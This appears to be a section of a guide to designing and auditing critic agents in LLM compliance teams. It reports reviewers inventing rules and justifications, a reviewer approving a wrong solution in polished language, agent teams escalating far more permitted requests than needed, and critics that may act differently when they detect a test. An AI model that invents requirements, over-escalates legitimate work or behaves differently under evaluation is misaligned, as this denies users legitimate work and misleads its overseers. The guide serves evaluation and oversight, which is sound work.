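A critic that has to say what would change its verdict is easier to test. In *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026), each adviser to a simulated chief executive gives a preferred plan, a reason, the main risk and the condition under which it would oppose a proposal. In the fitness app example, the critic might oppose the launch unless the register contains an article that permits sending health data abroad. The manager can check the register, and if the critic still objects when such an article is found, its condition was not the real reason. Dai and colleagues had one model play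 all the advisers and did not test whether stating the condition improved decisions.

Reviewers can also be more accurate when they give their reason before their verdict. When Mahmud had three weaker reviewers do this, their accuracy rose by 8 points on average. Telling them to trace the logic step by step but still give the verdict first slightly lowered their accuracy. Combining step-by-step tracing with the reason-first order raised it by 11 to 16 points. A harness can enforce this order with a form that puts the evidence field first and the verdict field last.

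AI agents can make up reasons as easily as citations. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) describes a reviewer that rejected an answer about bishops on a chessboard using a formula it never justified, which gave 42 instead of the correct 38. The weakest reviewer in the same study approved a wrong solution by repeating its steps in polished language. A compliance team should therefore require reviewers to quote the provision behind each objection or approval, so that a program can compare the quotation with the register.

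Many developers would also tell the critic not to invent rules. No published experiment seems to compare critics with and without such an instruction, but two results suggest that it isn't enough. Mahmud's prompt told reviewers to judge only the code in front of them, and some still invented requirements, such as rules about timing or coding style. Alrajeh's models had a similar instruction and still fabricated answers about Saudi law. Neither study tested its models without the instruction, so it may have prevented some inventions. It takes only one line, so it is worth including, but a harness that rejects any requirement without a source is a stronger safeguard.

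### Deciding, inquiring or escalating

When agents disagree, a manager doesn't have to pick a winner. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, propose using the pattern of the agents' decisions and reasons to choose what to do next. Their example is content moderation, where agents decide whether to keep or remove a post. A program measures how similar the agents' written reasons are by averaging over all pairs of agents,

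*s* = 2/(*n*(*n* − 1)) · ∑ᵢ<ⱼ sim(*r*ᵢ, *r*ⱼ),

where *n* is the number of agents and *r*ᵢ is the reasoning of agent *i*. It then compares *s* with one threshold, and the share of agents that support the most popular decision with another. This gives four cases. The last two columns of the table come from a check on 600 posts, for which the researchers knew how much human annotators had disagreed, on a scale of 0 to 1.

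| Reasons | Decisions | Default action | Posts | Human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Same | Decide | 24 | 0.64 |
| Different | Same | Decide, and keep the different reasons | 118 | 0.35 |
| Different | Different | Look for more information | 382 | 0.75 |
| Similar | Different | Escalate to a person | 76 | 0.78 |

Agents that give different reasons may have understood the case differently, and more information could resolve their disagreement. If they describe the case the same way but reach different decisions, they probably weigh the same considerations differently, and Wawer and Chudziak think a person should decide. Legal requirements and high risks override these defaults.

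The check only partly supports the proposal. As predicted, people disagreed more about posts that divided the agents. But the two kinds of disagreement had almost the same score, even though the rules treat them differently. The 24 posts on which agents agreed for similar reasons also divided people quite strongly, yet the rules would have the system decide these directly. Nobody has tested whether following the rules leads to better decisions.

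For compliance work, the most dangerous rule is the one for agents that reach the same decision for similar reasons. If every agent in the fitness app team remembered the same false Article 57, the team would fit this pattern. The proposal makes more sense when the agents all have the text of the law but disagree about what it means.

Teams can also send too many cases to a person. In *DiscernBench*, a single agent escalated 3.79% of the requests it should have accepted or refused, on average across eight models, while a team of three specialists and a final agent escalated 28.27%. Part of the increase was by design, because the specialists checked for policy violations, hidden harm and a need for oversight, and none looked for reasons to proceed. But the final agents also weighed the advice unevenly. Mistral-Small followed a lone specialist 69.8% of the time when it recommended escalating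 and 0.2% of the time when it recommended complying. Letting a lone objection change the outcome is useful only if the objector is usually right.

### Auditing a critic

A developer can find out whether a critic passes the sensitivity and consequence tests with an audit in five steps.

1. Collect about 100 past plans, and have a person with access to the law confirm that each is sound.
2. Make a copy of each plan and plant one flaw in it, such as an invented article, a real article on another subject, a repealed rule or a prohibition that doesn't exist. Vary how obvious the flaws are.
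3. Give the critic one plan at a time, in random order and with no memory of the others.
4. Count how often it names the planted flaw, and how often it objects to the sound version.
5. Let the manager decide about ten times with an objection and ten times with a neutral message in its place. Do this separately for correct and mistaken objections.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* is a good model for the second step. Its planted citation errors range from a slightly misquoted value to a reversed conclusion, so the results show how serious an error must be before a reviewer notices it.

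The fifth step measures the effects of correct and mistaken objections separately because a manager can respond too readily to any objection. Suppose correct objections lower the approval rate for flawed plans from 90% to 30%, and mistaken objections lower the rate for sound plans from 90% to 35%. The critic influences the manager, but the manager hardly distinguishes correct objections from mistaken ones. A developer who measured only the flawed plans would think the team worked well.

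Published figures rarely allow this comparison. *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (2026) reports more than most. Its critic caught 87% of genuine issues, about one in eight of its flags was wrong, and 78% of flags led to a revision. But these figures don't give the share of sound cases that the critic flagged, and nobody tested whether the agent would have revised its work without the flags.

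The model runs for the audit would cost about 1,400 dollars. Testing 100 pairs of plans and 50 objections takes 200 runs of the critic and 1,000 of the manager. The estimate assumes 1.16 dollars per run, which is what Claude Fable 5.1 cost per case in the Thai benchmark. Confirming that the plans are sound will probably cost more, because at half an hour per plan it takes 50 hours of a qualified person's time. The results are only moderately precise. If the critic names 80 of 100 planted flaws, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, and halving it would take four times as many plans.

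A good audit result doesn't guarantee that the critic will catch real flaws, which Mahmud's reviewers missed more often than planted ones. The audit also can't cover kinds of flaws that nobody thought to plant, and a critic may behave differently if it can tell a test from real work. Mistakes in the test material can distort the results too. Mahmud found six designs labelled as buggy that worked and had failed only because of quirks in the simulator. They accounted for half of the bugs that the reviewers seemed to miss. A person should therefore recheck every planted flaw that the critic doesn't find.

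The developer has to repeat the audit after changing the model, the role prompt or the sources. Because each run starts afresh, the audit would miss a manager that gradually stops responding to its critic over a long project. The shrinking replies to the contrarian in Counsel's test suggest this might happen.
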